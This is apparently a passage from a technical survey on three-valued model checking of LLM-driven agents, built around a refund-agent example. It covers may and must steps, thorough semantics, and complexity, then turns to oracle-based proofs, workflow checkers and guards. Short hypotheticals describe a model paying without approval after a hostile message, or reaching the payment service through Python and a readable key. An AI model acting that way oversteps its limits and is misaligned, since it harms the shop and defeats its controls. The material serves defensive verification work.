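| r → m, h → p, p → c, c → c | must steps |
| m → m, m → h, m → p, m → c | may steps |
| m → {m, h, p, c} | must step to a set |
| $d$ at $c$ | unknown label |

$EX\,f$ is also true if $f$ is true at every member of such a set, because $f$ will then hold whichever member the agent moves to. Similarly, $AX\,f$ is false if $f$ is false at every member.

The following property is true in every completion, but the checker can prove it only with the set-valued step:

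$$AG(m \Rightarrow EX(m \vee EF\,c)).$$

It means that whenever it is the model's turn, some next step leads either back to the model or to a state from which the agent can close the case. One can check this by examining each member of the set in turn.

- At $m$, the fact $m$ is true.
- At $h$, the must steps h → p → c reach a closed case.
- At $p$, the must step p → c does.
- At $c$, the case is already closed.

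All four members satisfy the inner formula, so $EX(m \vee EF\,c)$ is true at $m$ and the whole property is true. Without the set-valued step, the verdict is unknown, because proving $EX$ requires a must step out of $m$ and there is none.

The same gap can lead a checker to verify a claim but return "unknown" for a weaker one. Suppose the programmer removes the option of asking for more details, which leaves m → h, m → p and m → c. All three lead to $c$, so a checker with only may and must steps returns "true" for $AF\,c$, "every case is eventually closed". But it returns "unknown" for the weaker claim $EF\,c$, "a case can be closed". With a must step from $m$ to the set {h, p, c}, it returns "true" for both.

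The set-valued step does not settle P3, because a model that closes every case also picks an option every time.

Whether the step belongs in the graph depends on the orchestration code as much as on the model. The code has to produce one of the four actions every time, even when the model's reply is garbled or doesn't arrive within the time limit. If a malformed reply can crash the agent, the set needs a fifth member for the crashed state, and the property above becomes unknown again.

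Varshosaz and Mousavi (2019) use a stricter variant, the *1-selecting* modal transition system, to model software that comes in many versions. Each finished system contains exactly one member of the set. This would allow the five-state refund agent only 4 of the 15 possible choices of steps out of $m$. The variant suits a feature that a manufacturer selects once per product. It is usually too strict for a language model, which can send one customer's case for review and close another's.

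Shoham and Grumberg note that the number of set-valued steps can grow exponentially with the number of states, since each subset of states is a possible target. Even the refund agent, with five states, has 31 non-empty subsets. This is mostly a problem for tools that derive the steps automatically from a large program. An engineer who writes them by hand needs about one for each place where the code calls the model.

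### Must steps without a matching may step

*Mixed transition systems* can express much the same thing with ordinary arrows. They drop the rule that every must step is also a may step, and they use overlapping states. For the refund agent, one adds a state $x$ that stands for "at $m$, $h$, $p$ or $c$" and draws a must step from $m$ to $x$. The four may steps out of $m$ remain, and there is no may step to $x$ because those four already cover every possibility.

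This graph shows that the agent always has a next step at $m$, but it does not prove the property about closing cases, at least under the usual step-by-step evaluation. At $x$ the fact $m$ is unknown and no must path leads to $c$, so $m \vee EF\,c$ is unknown there, although it is true at each of the four states $x$ stands for.

Wei, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *On the Consistency, Expressiveness, and Precision of Partial Modeling Formalisms*, found the same loss in a program with an integer variable $x$. A set-valued step leads from "$x$ is even and not positive" to two states, "$x$ is positive and odd" and "$x$ is positive and even". When they replace these two states with the single state "$x$ is positive", the claim that the program can reach an odd, non-positive $x$ changes from true to unknown.

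The proposed remedy changes the evaluation so that, before each "next" operator, the checker also counts a merged state as satisfying $f$ if all the states that make it up do. With this rule, the checker can prove exactly as much using mixed systems as using systems with set-valued steps. Mixed systems are also easier to store as binary decision diagrams, which many symbolic model checkers use to encode large sets of states compactly.

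Wei and colleagues tested the new evaluation on generated programs with up to 250 integer variables. From one set of starting states, the usual evaluation returned "unknown" for two of three properties, and the new one returned "true" for both. On the largest program, the new evaluation took 55 seconds instead of 29 for one of these properties and 0.2 seconds instead of 55 for the other.

Mixed systems allow an engineer to write contradictory models. If a graph has a must step from $m$ to $p$ but its only may step out of $m$ leads to $c$, then $EX\,p$ is true because of the must step and false because no may step reaches $p$. No real system fits such a graph. Wei and colleagues therefore use a fourth verdict, "inconsistent", and give a condition on the steps, checkable in polynomial time.

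### Everything beyond a call

Sometimes the agent hands a case to something the engineer knows even less about than the language model. If the shop's code passes a case to a payment company's agent, that agent may have its own tools and may call other agents, so the engineer has no list of options to draw. The engineer can instead model the call as a step to the all-unknown state $s_?$, which Bruns and Godefroid devised for unexplored parts of a large graph. Every fact is unknown from then on.

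Despite its loop, $s_?$ also covers an outside agent that finishes and hands the case back to the shop's own code, because $s_?$ is less complete than every other state. However, the checker can no longer use the information it has about the shop's code after the return. For instance, if the engineer replaces the steps out of $h$ with a step to $s_?$, "an approved refund is always paid" becomes unknown again.

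An engineer who knows something about the component can add it to the model. For example, if the outside agent has no access to the customer database, the engineer can keep "the database is unchanged" true at the otherwise unknown state, and the loop then keeps it true for the rest of the run. This is correct only if nothing after the call can alter the database, including the shop's own code once it resumes. Automata with black-box states, a related notation, similarly leave a whole sub-machine open but allow the run to return from it.

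Bruns and Godefroid also describe an older notation of Robin Milner's that lies between a list of may steps and a completely unknown state. It marks a state and an action to show that the graph may be missing some steps with that action, though the steps it includes certainly exist. This may be the most accurate description available for an agent that can write and run its own programs, because the engineer knows some things it can do at a given point but cannot list the rest. "Some next step leads to $f$" is then true if a listed step leads to a state where $f$ is true, and unknown otherwise.

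### How much each notation can express

Godefroid and Jagadeesan proved that partial Kripke structures, modal transition systems and Kripke modal transition systems are equally expressive, meaning each model in one notation has an equivalent in each of the others. To move from labels to steps, for example, they add one state and turn each basic fact into a step to it. The step is a must step if the fact is true, a may step if it is unknown, and absent if it is false. The translations take linear time, so three-valued checking has no higher complexity, in order of magnitude, than ordinary checking in any of these notations.

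The formalisms are equally expressive, but translating between them does not preserve the set of states. Expressing a doubtful step with labels requires copying states and rewriting the formula. A model of the refund agent that keeps its original five states therefore needs may steps to express doubtful ones.

Whether set-valued steps make a partial model more expressive depends on the definition of expressiveness. Wei and colleagues show that Kripke modal transition systems, mixed systems and systems with set-valued steps can all describe the same collections of real systems. Gazda and Willemse (2012), in *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction*, compare two definitions from the literature and find that neither implies the other. Under the more widely used definition, Kripke modal transition systems are strictly less expressive than systems with set-valued steps.

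The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about what a new state can mean. Wei and colleagues fix in advance which real situations each state represents, so their translation can introduce a state that means exactly "$h$ or $p$". In a graph with only labels, a new state where $h$ and $p$ are both unknown might satisfy neither. The refund agent's engineer usually has only labels, which is a reason to write the set-valued step explicitly.

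All of these notations are incomplete for branching-time properties, the kind that CTL expresses. Dams and Namjoshi (2004) show with simple examples that an infinite program can have such a property even though no finite modal, three-valued or mixed model is enough to prove it.

A model can also use more than three truth values. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) lets both labels and steps take values from larger sets, which can include a value for conflicting reports from two sources. May and must steps are a special case. The paper's formulas express whether a group of agents can force an outcome, and the computation needed for checking grows only linearly with the number of values. For a single language model inside known code, three values and the notations below are normally enough.

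| Notation | What it records about the component | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | Every listed option really occurs | One ordinary check, but wrong answers if some option never occurs |
| Unknown labels | A fact about its output is open | Two ordinary checks; doubtful steps need copied states and a rewritten formula |
| May and must steps | Each option may or may not occur | Same order as an ordinary check; cannot record that the component always picks something |
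| Must step to a set | It always picks some option from the set | About one extra step per call by hand; possibly exponentially many when a tool derives them |
| Mixed system | The same, by way of a merged state | Compact to store; needs a consistency test and a more precise evaluation |
| All-unknown state | Nothing | One extra state; the checker loses everything it knew about later steps |

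## Where do unknown verdicts come from?

Four of the refund agent's six verdicts (P1, P2, P3 and P6) are "unknown". The shop can't tell from this verdict alone what to do next. The engineer can resolve some unknowns by learning more about the language model, but others require rewriting the formula, splitting a state or giving the checker more time. For some questions, no algorithm is guaranteed to find an answer.

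Looking for an *opposite pair* helps tell these cases apart. An opposite pair is two completions of the same partial model, one that satisfies the property and one that violates it.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The property depends on what the component does | P1: the model may or may not pay at once | Find an opposite pair that fits everything known about the code |
| The evaluation loses a connection | "$q$ and ($p$ or not $p$)", with $p$ unknown | Show that no opposite pair exists |
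| The model merges states that differ | Large and small refunds share one state | Check whether the code rules out one half of the pair |
| The modelled state does not determine a fact | P6: personal data in a message | Split the state on that fact and see whether the verdict changes |
| Time or memory ran out | A search that stops after three steps | Raise the limit and run the checker again |
| The question is undecidable | What a team can achieve when each member sees only part of the state | Look for a proof; no run of the checker can reveal it |

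One verdict can have several of these causes at once.

### What an opposite pair tells the engineer

The two completions in an opposite pair for P1 can differ in a single step, m → p, so the shop has to find out whether the model can ever go straight to payment.

An engineer can narrow down any opposite pair whose two graphs have the same states. Starting from one completion, change one unknown at a time until it becomes the other, adding steps before removing any so that every state always has a way out. The property is true at one end and false at the other, so some single change along the way must flip it. For the refund agent, the narrowed pairs are:

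| | First completion | The change that flips the verdict | What the shop has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | only m → h (true) | add m → p | Can the model pay at once? |
| P2 | only m → c (true) | add m → m | Can the model keep asking for details forever? |
| P3 | only m → c (false) | add m → h | Does the model ever send a case for review? |
| P6 | only m → c, with $d$ false (true) | make $d$ true | Can a closing message contain personal data? |

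The question for P3 settles the property only if the answer is yes, because a model that never sends a case for review might still pay at once, which also makes P3 true.

Looking only at completions with the original five states can miss an opposite pair. Take the property "the model can ask for more details every time, or it never can":

$$AG(m \Rightarrow EX\,m)\ \vee\ AG(m \Rightarrow \neg EX\,m).$$

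All 30 of the five-state completions satisfy the formula, because each either includes the step $m \to m$ or doesn't. But a completion with two copies of $m$, in which the model can ask only on its first turn, violates it, so the unknown verdict is genuine. Bruns and Godefroid limit the search for larger completions by showing that if any completion satisfies a CTL formula, there is one whose size is at most the number of states in the partial model times an exponential in the length of the formula.

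### When the evaluation loses a connection

A verdict can be unknown even when no pair of completions gives opposite verdicts. The usual evaluation, the *step-by-step semantics*, returns "unknown" for $d \vee \neg d$ because it treats the two occurrences of $d$ as if they could vary independently. It can also return "unknown" in this way for formulas that are not true in every system. Bruns and Godefroid's example is $q \wedge (p \vee \neg p)$, which is unknown at a state where $q$ is true and $p$ is unknown, although every completion satisfies it.

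Bruns and Godefroid therefore defined a second evaluation, the *thorough semantics*. A formula is

- true if every completion satisfies it,
- false if every completion violates it,
- unknown otherwise, which means that an opposite pair exists.

A checker can compute the verdict by testing whether some completion satisfies the formula and whether some completion violates it. If none satisfies it, the verdict is false, and if none violates it, the verdict is true. Bruns and Godefroid call the first test *generalized model checking* because it includes two older problems. It is ordinary model checking when the model has no unknowns, and when everything in the model is unknown, it is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any system could satisfy the formula.

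The thorough semantics never overturns a definite step-by-step verdict. It only turns some unknowns into "true" or "false". The refund agent provides an example in "if the model can ever pay at once, then payment can be reached":

$$EF(m \wedge EX\,p) \Rightarrow EF\,p.$$

Both sides are unknown, so the step-by-step verdict is unknown, although the claim could hardly be false.

The losses also occur with formulas that do not look redundant. Godefroid gives three short programs that call a function $f$ about which the checker has no information. The checker is in much the same position with orchestration code that calls a language model. The notation "x, y = 1, 0" sets both variables at once.

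| Program | Property | Step-by-step | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y = 1, 0; then x, y = f(x), f(y); then x, y = 1, 0 | If y is ever odd, then x or y is odd at every point | unknown | true |
| x, y = 1, 0; then x, y = 2·f(x), f(y); then x, y = 1, 0 | y is odd at some point, and at every point x is odd or y is even | unknown | false |
| x = 1; then x = f(x) | x is always odd | unknown | unknown |

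In the second program, y can be odd only after the middle assignment. At that point x is even, because it is twice a whole number. The property therefore fails for every choice of $f$, because its second half fails if $f$ makes y odd and its first half fails if $f$ makes y even.

Godefroid and Piterman (2009), in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, discuss how existing program checkers handle a closely related property of the second program. When the answer is inconclusive, these tools analyse the code of $f$, if they have it, and the analysis may never end. If $f$ is a language model, there is no useful code to analyse, so a verdict that holds for every possible $f$ is even more valuable.

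### What a thorough check costs

Thorough checking is at least as hard as satisfiability, because satisfiability is the special case where everything is unknown. Godefroid's lecture notes list how the cost grows with the length of the formula:

| Logic | Ordinary or step-by-step check | Generalized model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic (no time) | linear | NP-complete |
| Basic modal logic ("next" only) | linear | PSPACE-complete |
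| CTL | linear | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

In each entry, "complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. A PSPACE-complete problem needs only polynomial memory but may take a very long time. EXPTIME allows time exponential in the formula's length $n$, and 2EXPTIME allows an exponential of an exponential. For $n = 10$, $2^n$ is 1,024, while $2^{2^n}$ is about $10^{308}$.

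Bruns and Godefroid stated in 2000 that the problem was EXPTIME-complete for LTL. Godefroid and Piterman later found a flaw in the proof and showed that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

An example in their paper shows why LTL is so hard. A state $s_0$, where $p$ is unknown, has one step to a state where $p$ is true and another to a state where $p$ is false. The property holds if $p$ has the same value now as at the next state. Each path could satisfy it alone, given the right value of $p$ at $s_0$, but a completion has to fix that value before the paths divide, and no single value works for both. The faulty proof used a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible moves at each step and cannot reliably keep track of all the paths that share one label. A deterministic automaton repairs the proof, but it can have a doubly exponential number of states. Checking only whether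 each path can satisfy the property separately is EXPSPACE-complete, so exponential memory is enough.

To prove that no faster method exists, Godefroid and Piterman use a partial model of a component that nobody has built yet. The graph fixes which inputs can arrive and leaves the outputs unknown. A completion is then a rule for responding to every sequence of inputs, so a good completion exists exactly when some component could meet the specification. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that deciding whether such a component exists is 2EXPTIME-hard. For an agent, a thorough "false" likewise means that no language model, however good, could make the property true inside this code.

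In practice, checking takes less time than the bounds suggest, because they describe the worst case and formulas are usually short. For CTL, the time grows at most quadratically with the size of the graph. For LTL, it grows linearly for safety properties and quadratically for response properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Only the LTL search for a satisfying completion takes a lot of computation. The search for a violating completion is one ordinary check on a graph that contains every way of filling in the labels.

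### Formulas that need no thorough check

Gurfinkel and Chechik (2005) point out in *How Thorough Is Thorough Enough?* that a thorough check that ends in "unknown" takes a great deal of computation and does not help the engineer improve the model. It would be useful to know in advance when the check is pointless.

Godefroid and Huth (2005), in *Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking*, give a quick test. Push every "not" inwards, as for the method of two ordinary checks. If no fact then appears both with and without a "not", the two semantics always agree on the formula, which Godefroid and Huth call *self-minimizing*. Many common patterns pass:

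- $EF\,p$: $p$ is possible
- $AG(p \Rightarrow AF\,q)$: $q$ always follows $p$ eventually
- $AG(q \Rightarrow AG\,\neg p)$: after $q$, $p$ never happens

All six of the refund agent's properties also pass the test, because no fact appears twice in any of them. A formula can fail the test and still be self-minimizing. One example is $(\neg a \vee b) \wedge (\neg b \vee a)$, which is true exactly when $a$ and $b$ have the same value.

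The test checks for connections between labels, so it can miss connections between steps. Nejati, Gheorghiu and Chechik note in *Thorough Checking Revisited* that it works for partial Kripke structures but not for all partial models. An example is $EF(m \wedge AX\,c \wedge EX\,p)$ on the refund agent's graph with may steps. The formula describes a model that can only close cases and can also pay. Each fact appears once, without a "not", so the formula passes the test. But the step-by-step verdict is unknown, because $AX\,c$ and $EX\,p$ are both unknown at $m$. Every completion violates the formula, since no state is both $p$ and $c$.

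For formulas that are not self-minimizing, one can try *semantic minimization*. This means rewriting the formula so that a step-by-step check of the new version answers the generalized model-checking question about the old one. Nejati and colleagues do this in two moves. Their example is $AG\,q \wedge A[p\ U\ \neg q]$, "$q$ always holds, and $p$ holds until $q$ fails". The first move collects everything that the formula demands of each state:

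$$A[(p \wedge q)\ U\ (q \wedge \neg q \wedge AX\,AG\,q)].$$

The second move replaces any condition that requires both a fact and its opposite with "false", which leaves $A[(p \wedge q)\ U\ \text{false}]$. A step-by-step checker returns "false" for this formula on any graph, because the "until" requires "false" to hold eventually, which is impossible. The same checker can return "unknown" for the original formula.

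Nejati and colleagues turn this into a procedure for thorough checking. It first runs the step-by-step check and stops if the verdict is definite. Otherwise, it applies a self-minimization test suited to the model and returns "unknown" if the formula passes. If the formula fails, the procedure rewrites it and checks the new version. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original, so this last check can still require much more computation, but it runs only when it might help.

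Godefroid and Huth proved that every formula of propositional logic, basic modal logic or the mu-calculus can be rewritten as a minimization in the same logic, but that some CTL and LTL formulas cannot. The CTL formula $A[(EX\,a)\ U\ (a \Rightarrow b)]$, for instance, has a minimization in the mu-calculus but none in CTL. A tool that accepts only CTL therefore cannot check the minimization of every CTL formula.

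### Merged states

Suppose the shop's code pays approved refunds of up to €100 immediately and sends larger ones to a second reviewer. The engineer who drew the graph used a single state $h$ for all approved refunds. Let $l$ mean "the refund is over €100" and $g$ "the case is with the second reviewer". The shop wants to check

$$AG((h \wedge l) \Rightarrow AX\,g),$$

"a large refund, once approved, goes to the second reviewer".

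Under the usual merging rule, a fact is true at the merged state only if it is true in every situation the state covers, and false only if it is false in all of them. So $l$ is unknown at $h$. The steps h → p and h → g are only may steps, because some refunds take one and some the other. The verdict is unknown, and an opposite pair exists because large refunds go from $h$ to $g$ in one completion and to $p$ in the other.

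A thorough check can't resolve this unknown, because it considers all completions of the graph, including ones that contradict the code. The engineer can resolve it by comparing the pair with the code, which never sends a large refund straight to $p$. The language model doesn't cause this kind of unknown, and refinement can remove it. Here, drawing separate states for large and small refunds makes the property true.

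Merging states sometimes produces an unknown verdict that a thorough check removes. Gurfinkel and Chechik describe a system with four states. In the first, $p$ is false and $q$ is true, and in the last, $p$ is true and $q$ is false. In the two middle states $q$ is true, but $p$ is false in one and true in the other. Merging these two states leaves $p$ unknown, which makes the step-by-step verdict for $A[(\neg p \wedge q)\ U\ p]$ unknown. But if $p$ is true in the merged state, the "until" is satisfied, and if $p$ is false, then $\neg p \wedge q$ holds there and $p$ follows in the last state. Every completion satisfies the formula, so a thorough check returns true and the engineer can leave the states merged.

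Gurfinkel and Chechik also find that the thorough check is unnecessary for properties about all paths when a program checker uses *predicate abstraction*, as many do. Predicate abstraction merges all situations that agree on a chosen list of facts, so the merged states have no unknown labels for those facts. Therefore, if the step-by-step check cannot prove a property about all paths, the completion that contains every possible step violates it, and the thorough check could not prove it either.

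### Facts that the modelled state does not determine

P6 is unknown because the state $c$ does not record the content of the closing message, so the value of $d$ is unknown there. P6 would remain unknown even if the engineer treated $c$ as another merged state and split it into one state where $d$ is true and another where it is false. The split would replace the unknown label with two may steps out of $m$, because the code does not determine which of the two states the agent enters.

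The next step is to write a program that reads the complete record of a run and returns the value of the fact. For "the message contains a sixteen-digit number", this takes a line or two. The fact is then precise, and only what the model writes remains unknown, as with P1. No such program exists for "the message contains personal data", because that phrase still lacks a formal definition. A first name and a street, for example, might identify one customer but not another. Even someone who knew every message the model would write could not finish labelling the graph. The shop has to replace $d$ with something more exact before any study of the language model can settle P6.

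### Searches that stop early

Jamroga and colleagues point out that a checker can return an inconclusive answer even when the model is complete. Their example is bounded model checking, which looks only at the first $n$ steps of each path. If $p$ occurs on every path within $n$ steps, then "eventually $p$" is true. Otherwise, $p$ might still occur later on the remaining paths, so the answer is unknown.

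If the refund agent cannot ask for more details, every case is eventually closed, and the longest route is r, m, h, p, c, which takes four steps. With a bound of three, the checker returns "unknown" for $AF\,c$, and with a bound of four it returns "true", even though neither the language model nor the code has changed. Tools that verify neural networks directly also return "unknown" when they run out of time. A checker should report timeouts separately from other unknowns, because a timeout is not evidence that the answer depends on the component.

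Memory runs out quickly when several agents work together, since every combination of their states is a state of the whole system. Ten independent refund agents with five states each have $5^{10}$ combined states, almost ten million. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) write in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* that models of real systems can be too large even to generate. Their method deletes variables from each agent's description before it builds any graph. As with merged states, only a "true" for a property about all paths is certain to carry over to the original system. Saving memory this way can therefore replace a timeout with an unknown due to merged states.

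### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Checking a CTL or LTL formula on a finite graph always ends, and so does a thorough check. In a richer logic such as first-order logic, which can make claims about all objects or some object, a checker can still decide whether a given finite model satisfies a formula, but Godefroid and Huth observe that generalized model checking is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. When everything in the model is unknown, the problem becomes satisfiability, which is undecidable for first-order logic.

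Undecidability can also arise without any unknown labels or steps, when we ask what a group of agents can bring about. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses such questions. The formula $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle\, F\,p$ means that the group $A$ has a strategy that guarantees that $p$ eventually holds, whatever the other agents do. Jamroga and colleagues note that many security properties take this form, since they require that unauthorized users have no strategy for breaking into the system.

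A strategy determines what an agent does based on what it has seen. Suppose an agent can make three different observations and take four actions. Without memory, it has $4^3 = 64$ possible strategies, and a checker can try them all. If it chooses based on its last two observations, there are nine possible pairs and $4^9 = 262{,}144$ strategies. An agent that remembers everything has infinitely many possible strategies.

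A checker can handle a single agent with infinitely many strategies by tracking the set of states consistent with what the agent has seen, because a finite graph has only finitely many such sets. With two agents that see different things, the first agent's best action may depend on what the second has seen, which may depend on what the second can infer about the first, and so on without limit. For any computer program, one can design a system in which the team succeeds only by acting out the program's steps. A checker that always answered correctly could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

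A three-valued checker can still answer some of these questions by solving two easier problems:

1. Limit the agents' memory to the last few observations. If the team has a winning strategy even so, the verdict is true, since agents with more memory can follow the same strategy.
2. Let every agent see the whole state. If the team has no winning strategy even then, the verdict is false, since seeing less cannot help.

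The verdict is unknown when any agent with the allowed memory would fail in some case, but an agent that could see the whole state would always succeed. Suppose a customer gives one of two order numbers, the screen goes blank, and the agent then has to type the number. An agent with no memory must do the same thing at every blank screen, so it fails for one of the numbers. An agent that could see the whole state would succeed, so the verdict is unknown. If the agent may remember one earlier observation, the verdict becomes true. If the customer instead chose the number after the agent had typed, even an agent that saw everything could fail, and the verdict would be false.

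Jamroga and colleagues cite two methods that use three-valued ATL to approximate what agents with partial information can achieve. One of them, by Francesco Belardinelli, Alessio Lomuscio and Vadim Malvone, approximates full memory with bounded memory, and the resulting algorithm cannot settle every case. Increasing the memory can turn an unknown into "true", but no general formula gives the amount of memory needed, because such a formula would make an undecidable problem decidable.

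## What can be proved about a software agent if nothing is assumed about its model?

The refund agent's verdicts for P1, P2, P3 and P6 are unknown because they depend on what the language model does. The shop could study the model to settle them. It could also change its orchestration code so that each property holds for every reply the model could give, and then prove it. A "true" verdict proved this way, which P4 already has, is the strongest available because the proof requires no knowledge of the model.

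### A stand-in that may return anything

To prove a property without assuming anything about the model, a verifier replaces the model with an *unconstrained oracle*, a stand-in that may return any value its interface allows and a different one on each call. The verifier must then show that the property holds for every sequence of values. Any real model produces one of those sequences, even if it samples at random, keeps data from earlier cases or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a customer's message.

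The orchestration code determines which values the interface allows, so the shop can install a different model without repeating the proof, even if the new model is far more capable. It has to repeat the proof if the new model comes with new tools, because these add values to the interface.

For a property about all execution paths, a "true" obtained this way agrees with a three-valued check in which every option is a may step. A program verifier can also handle the arguments of an action, such as the amount and account number in a payment request, or the file path in a read request, which can be any string. A small graph leaves out these arguments because it has to merge the cases into a few states, while a program verifier can prove a statement about all strings at once.

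### A proof for a small agent framework

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) carried out such a proof for PocketFlow, an open-source framework for building agents. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove the conditions a programmer attaches to the code. In their program, the language model is a method with no body. The declaration gives only its return type, `Action`, so Dafny has to allow for every value of that type.

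At each step the model supplies an action $a$, and the framework moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and produces an event $e$. Events are the agent's effects on the outside world, such as reading a file. If the framework rejects the action, it produces an event that has no effect. A policy $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ is true for acceptable steps and false for all others.

Moon and Varshney describe the framework twice. The abstract version is simple enough for a direct proof that every step satisfies its policy $\Pi_M$, whatever the actions are. The concrete version follows the framework's own control loop and has the policy $\Pi_I$. To carry the result over, they define which states and events of the two versions correspond, and prove three things:

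1. The initial states correspond.
2. If two states correspond and the concrete version can take a step with action $a$, the abstract version can take a step with the same action that produces a corresponding event and ends in a corresponding state.
3. If the abstract step satisfies $\Pi_M$, the matching concrete step satisfies $\Pi_I$.

By their soundness theorem, every step of the concrete version then satisfies $\Pi_I$, no matter what chooses the actions. The proof builds an abstract run alongside any concrete run. Condition 1 gives the starting point, and condition 2 gives each later abstract step, with the same action as the concrete step. Every abstract step satisfies $\Pi_M$ because the direct proof covered all sequences of actions. Condition 3 then gives $\Pi_I$ for every concrete step.

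The completeness preorder matches steps in both directions. This theorem needs only one direction because it covers properties of every run, so it cannot show that the agent is able to do something. For example, if the abstract version may reject actions, a concrete version that rejects all of them would meet the three conditions but do no work.

For PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney proved three properties, which hold for every sequence of the four types of action in its interface:

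- The agent reads only files under a chosen folder.
- It calls only tools on an allowed list.
- It never exceeds a set number of steps.

Writing specifications and proofs by hand is slow, so Moon and Varshney used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explore the code and Claude Opus 4.7 to write the Dafny. A mistake in a proof does no harm, because Dafny rejects it. They tried the method on two small agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. All four runs ended in complete proofs. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent. They have not yet applied the method to a large framework such as LangChain, where the interface may have dozens of action types.

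### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem's guarantee covers the outside world only if every effect the agent can have on it goes through the typed interface and appears as an event. Moon and Varshney call this condition *effect exclusivity*.

Suppose the refund agent's model can run Python, and the payment company's access key is in a file that Python can read. The model can then pay a customer by contacting the payment company directly. A proof that the orchestration code never takes the step m → p is still correct, but it no longer protects the shop. The shop has to keep the key where only the orchestration code can read it.

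A very general action causes a similar problem. If the interface includes "run this shell command", that single action can read files, send messages and move money, so a rule about types of action cannot allow one of these and forbid another. The guarantee is strongest when the interface is a short list of narrow actions.

The proof does not cover some parts of the system, including the code that turns the model's text into an `Action`, the Dafny compiler, the Python runtime and the operating system. Moon and Varshney recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, which limits the damage if one of these parts fails. Sandboxes have flaws too, and they cite a Linux kernel vulnerability that had existed for nearly ten years before anyone disclosed it.

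### Checking the workflow graph

Agentproof, Xavier and colleagues' tool for extracting an agent's graph of steps, takes far less effort because nobody has to write a proof. Most of the difficulty is in the extraction, since the four frameworks it supports describe agents in different ways. LangGraph programs list nodes and edges explicitly. In CrewAI the programmer lists tasks, and the graph depends on whether they run in sequence or under a manager. AutoGen uses the order in which agents speak, and Google ADK nests agents inside one another. Agentproof converts all of these into one kind of graph, with labels for tools, language models, routers and humans.

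Agentproof checks a rule about the order of events by turning it into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur and enters a violation state when the agent breaks the rule. Two states are enough for the rule "never call `drop_table`". Agentproof then searches all reachable pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. If it finds a pair with a violation state, it reports the path to that pair.

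Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written to include typical mistakes. Five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten violated a rule requiring human approval. These results show that the tool can find such defects, but not how common they are in real agents. The search over pairs also found a missing human review that ten random runs of the same workflow did not detect.

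The approval rule behind the 55 per cent requires only that the graph contain a human node somewhere. The refund agent would pass because its graph contains $h$, even though the path $r$, $m$, $p$ avoids it. Checking P1 requires Agentproof's optional search for paths that avoid human approval.

Agentproof runs in under a second on graphs of 5,000 nodes, but that time covers only the structural checks. The largest search in the evaluation over pairs of a graph node and an automaton state covered 24 pairs. Larger graphs should still be manageable, because the number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of automaton states.

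A third tool, *AgentVerify* (2026), treats the language model as an oracle inside a finite-state machine and offers 23 temporal-logic templates for rules such as "high-risk tools require prior approval". The evidence for it is thin. The evaluation checked recorded runs, so its results don't cover runs that did not occur. On 15 synthetic scenarios, the tool was 86.67 per cent accurate, compared with 80.00 per cent for simple checks before and after each action, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). AgentVerify's own runtime monitor scored 6.67 per cent. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

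### Violation or unknown?

None of these tools can return a third value. On the refund agent's graph, Agentproof's path check reports the path r, m, p as a violation of P1, and a Dafny proof of P1 would fail. A three-valued checker returns "unknown" because the model may never make the choice that the path depends on.

An engineer deciding whether to release the agent has good reason to want the alarm, because the code permits an unapproved payment, and a model that has never made one might do so after an update or a hostile message. Someone might also read "unknown" as "no problem found" and be reassured.

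A two-valued tool reports both P1 and P5 (no record is opened before an identity check) as violations, although they call for different responses. P5 fails with any model, so the shop has to change its code. P1 fails only with some models, so the shop can either change its code or establish that its model never pays at once. Two-valued tools can also report violations on paths that cannot occur. Agentproof treats every branch at a router as possible, including branches that the code's conditions rule out, and Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many false alarms this causes.

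The argument from caution also applies only to properties about all paths. Agentproof checks, for instance, that an exit is reachable from every node the agent can reach. The refund agent passes because Agentproof treats every option as real, including the step m → c, but the agent's model might never close a case, so the result is too optimistic.

For a property about all paths, an engineer can usually tell false from unknown with one more check. When the property fails, the engineer deletes every step that the model chooses and checks again, without counting a run that stops at the model as a failure. If the property still fails, the code alone is responsible and the property is false, as with P5. If it now passes, the verdict is normally unknown, as with P1, P2 and P6. The exception is a property that fails whichever option the model picks, because it is false but this test classes it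 as unknown. The must step to a set can catch such cases.

The shop can refuse to release the agent while P1 is unknown, and still record the verdict as unknown so that the engineers know where to look.

### Guards for the refund agent

A *guard* is orchestration code that blocks some of the learned component's choices. To settle P1, the shop removes "pay" from the actions the code will carry out for the model. This removes the step m → p from the graph, so the only way into p is h → p. Every payment now follows an approval, so P1 is true whatever the model replies.

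P2 requires a limit on how often the model can ask the customer for more details. Suppose the limit is three. The graph then needs four copies of $m$, from $m_0$ to $m_3$, to record how many questions the model has asked. At $m_3$ the only options are $h$ and $c$. The longest route is $r, m_0, m_1, m_2, m_3, h, p, c$, so every case closes within seven steps and P2 is true.

The two guards can interfere with each other. If the code responds to a forbidden "pay" by calling the model again, and the model returns "pay" every time, the case never closes, so P2 is unknown again. Garbled or missing replies can cause the same problem. The shop can avoid this by counting each forbidden, garbled or missing reply as one of the three questions. Once the limit is reached, the code sends the case for review unless the reply is "close".

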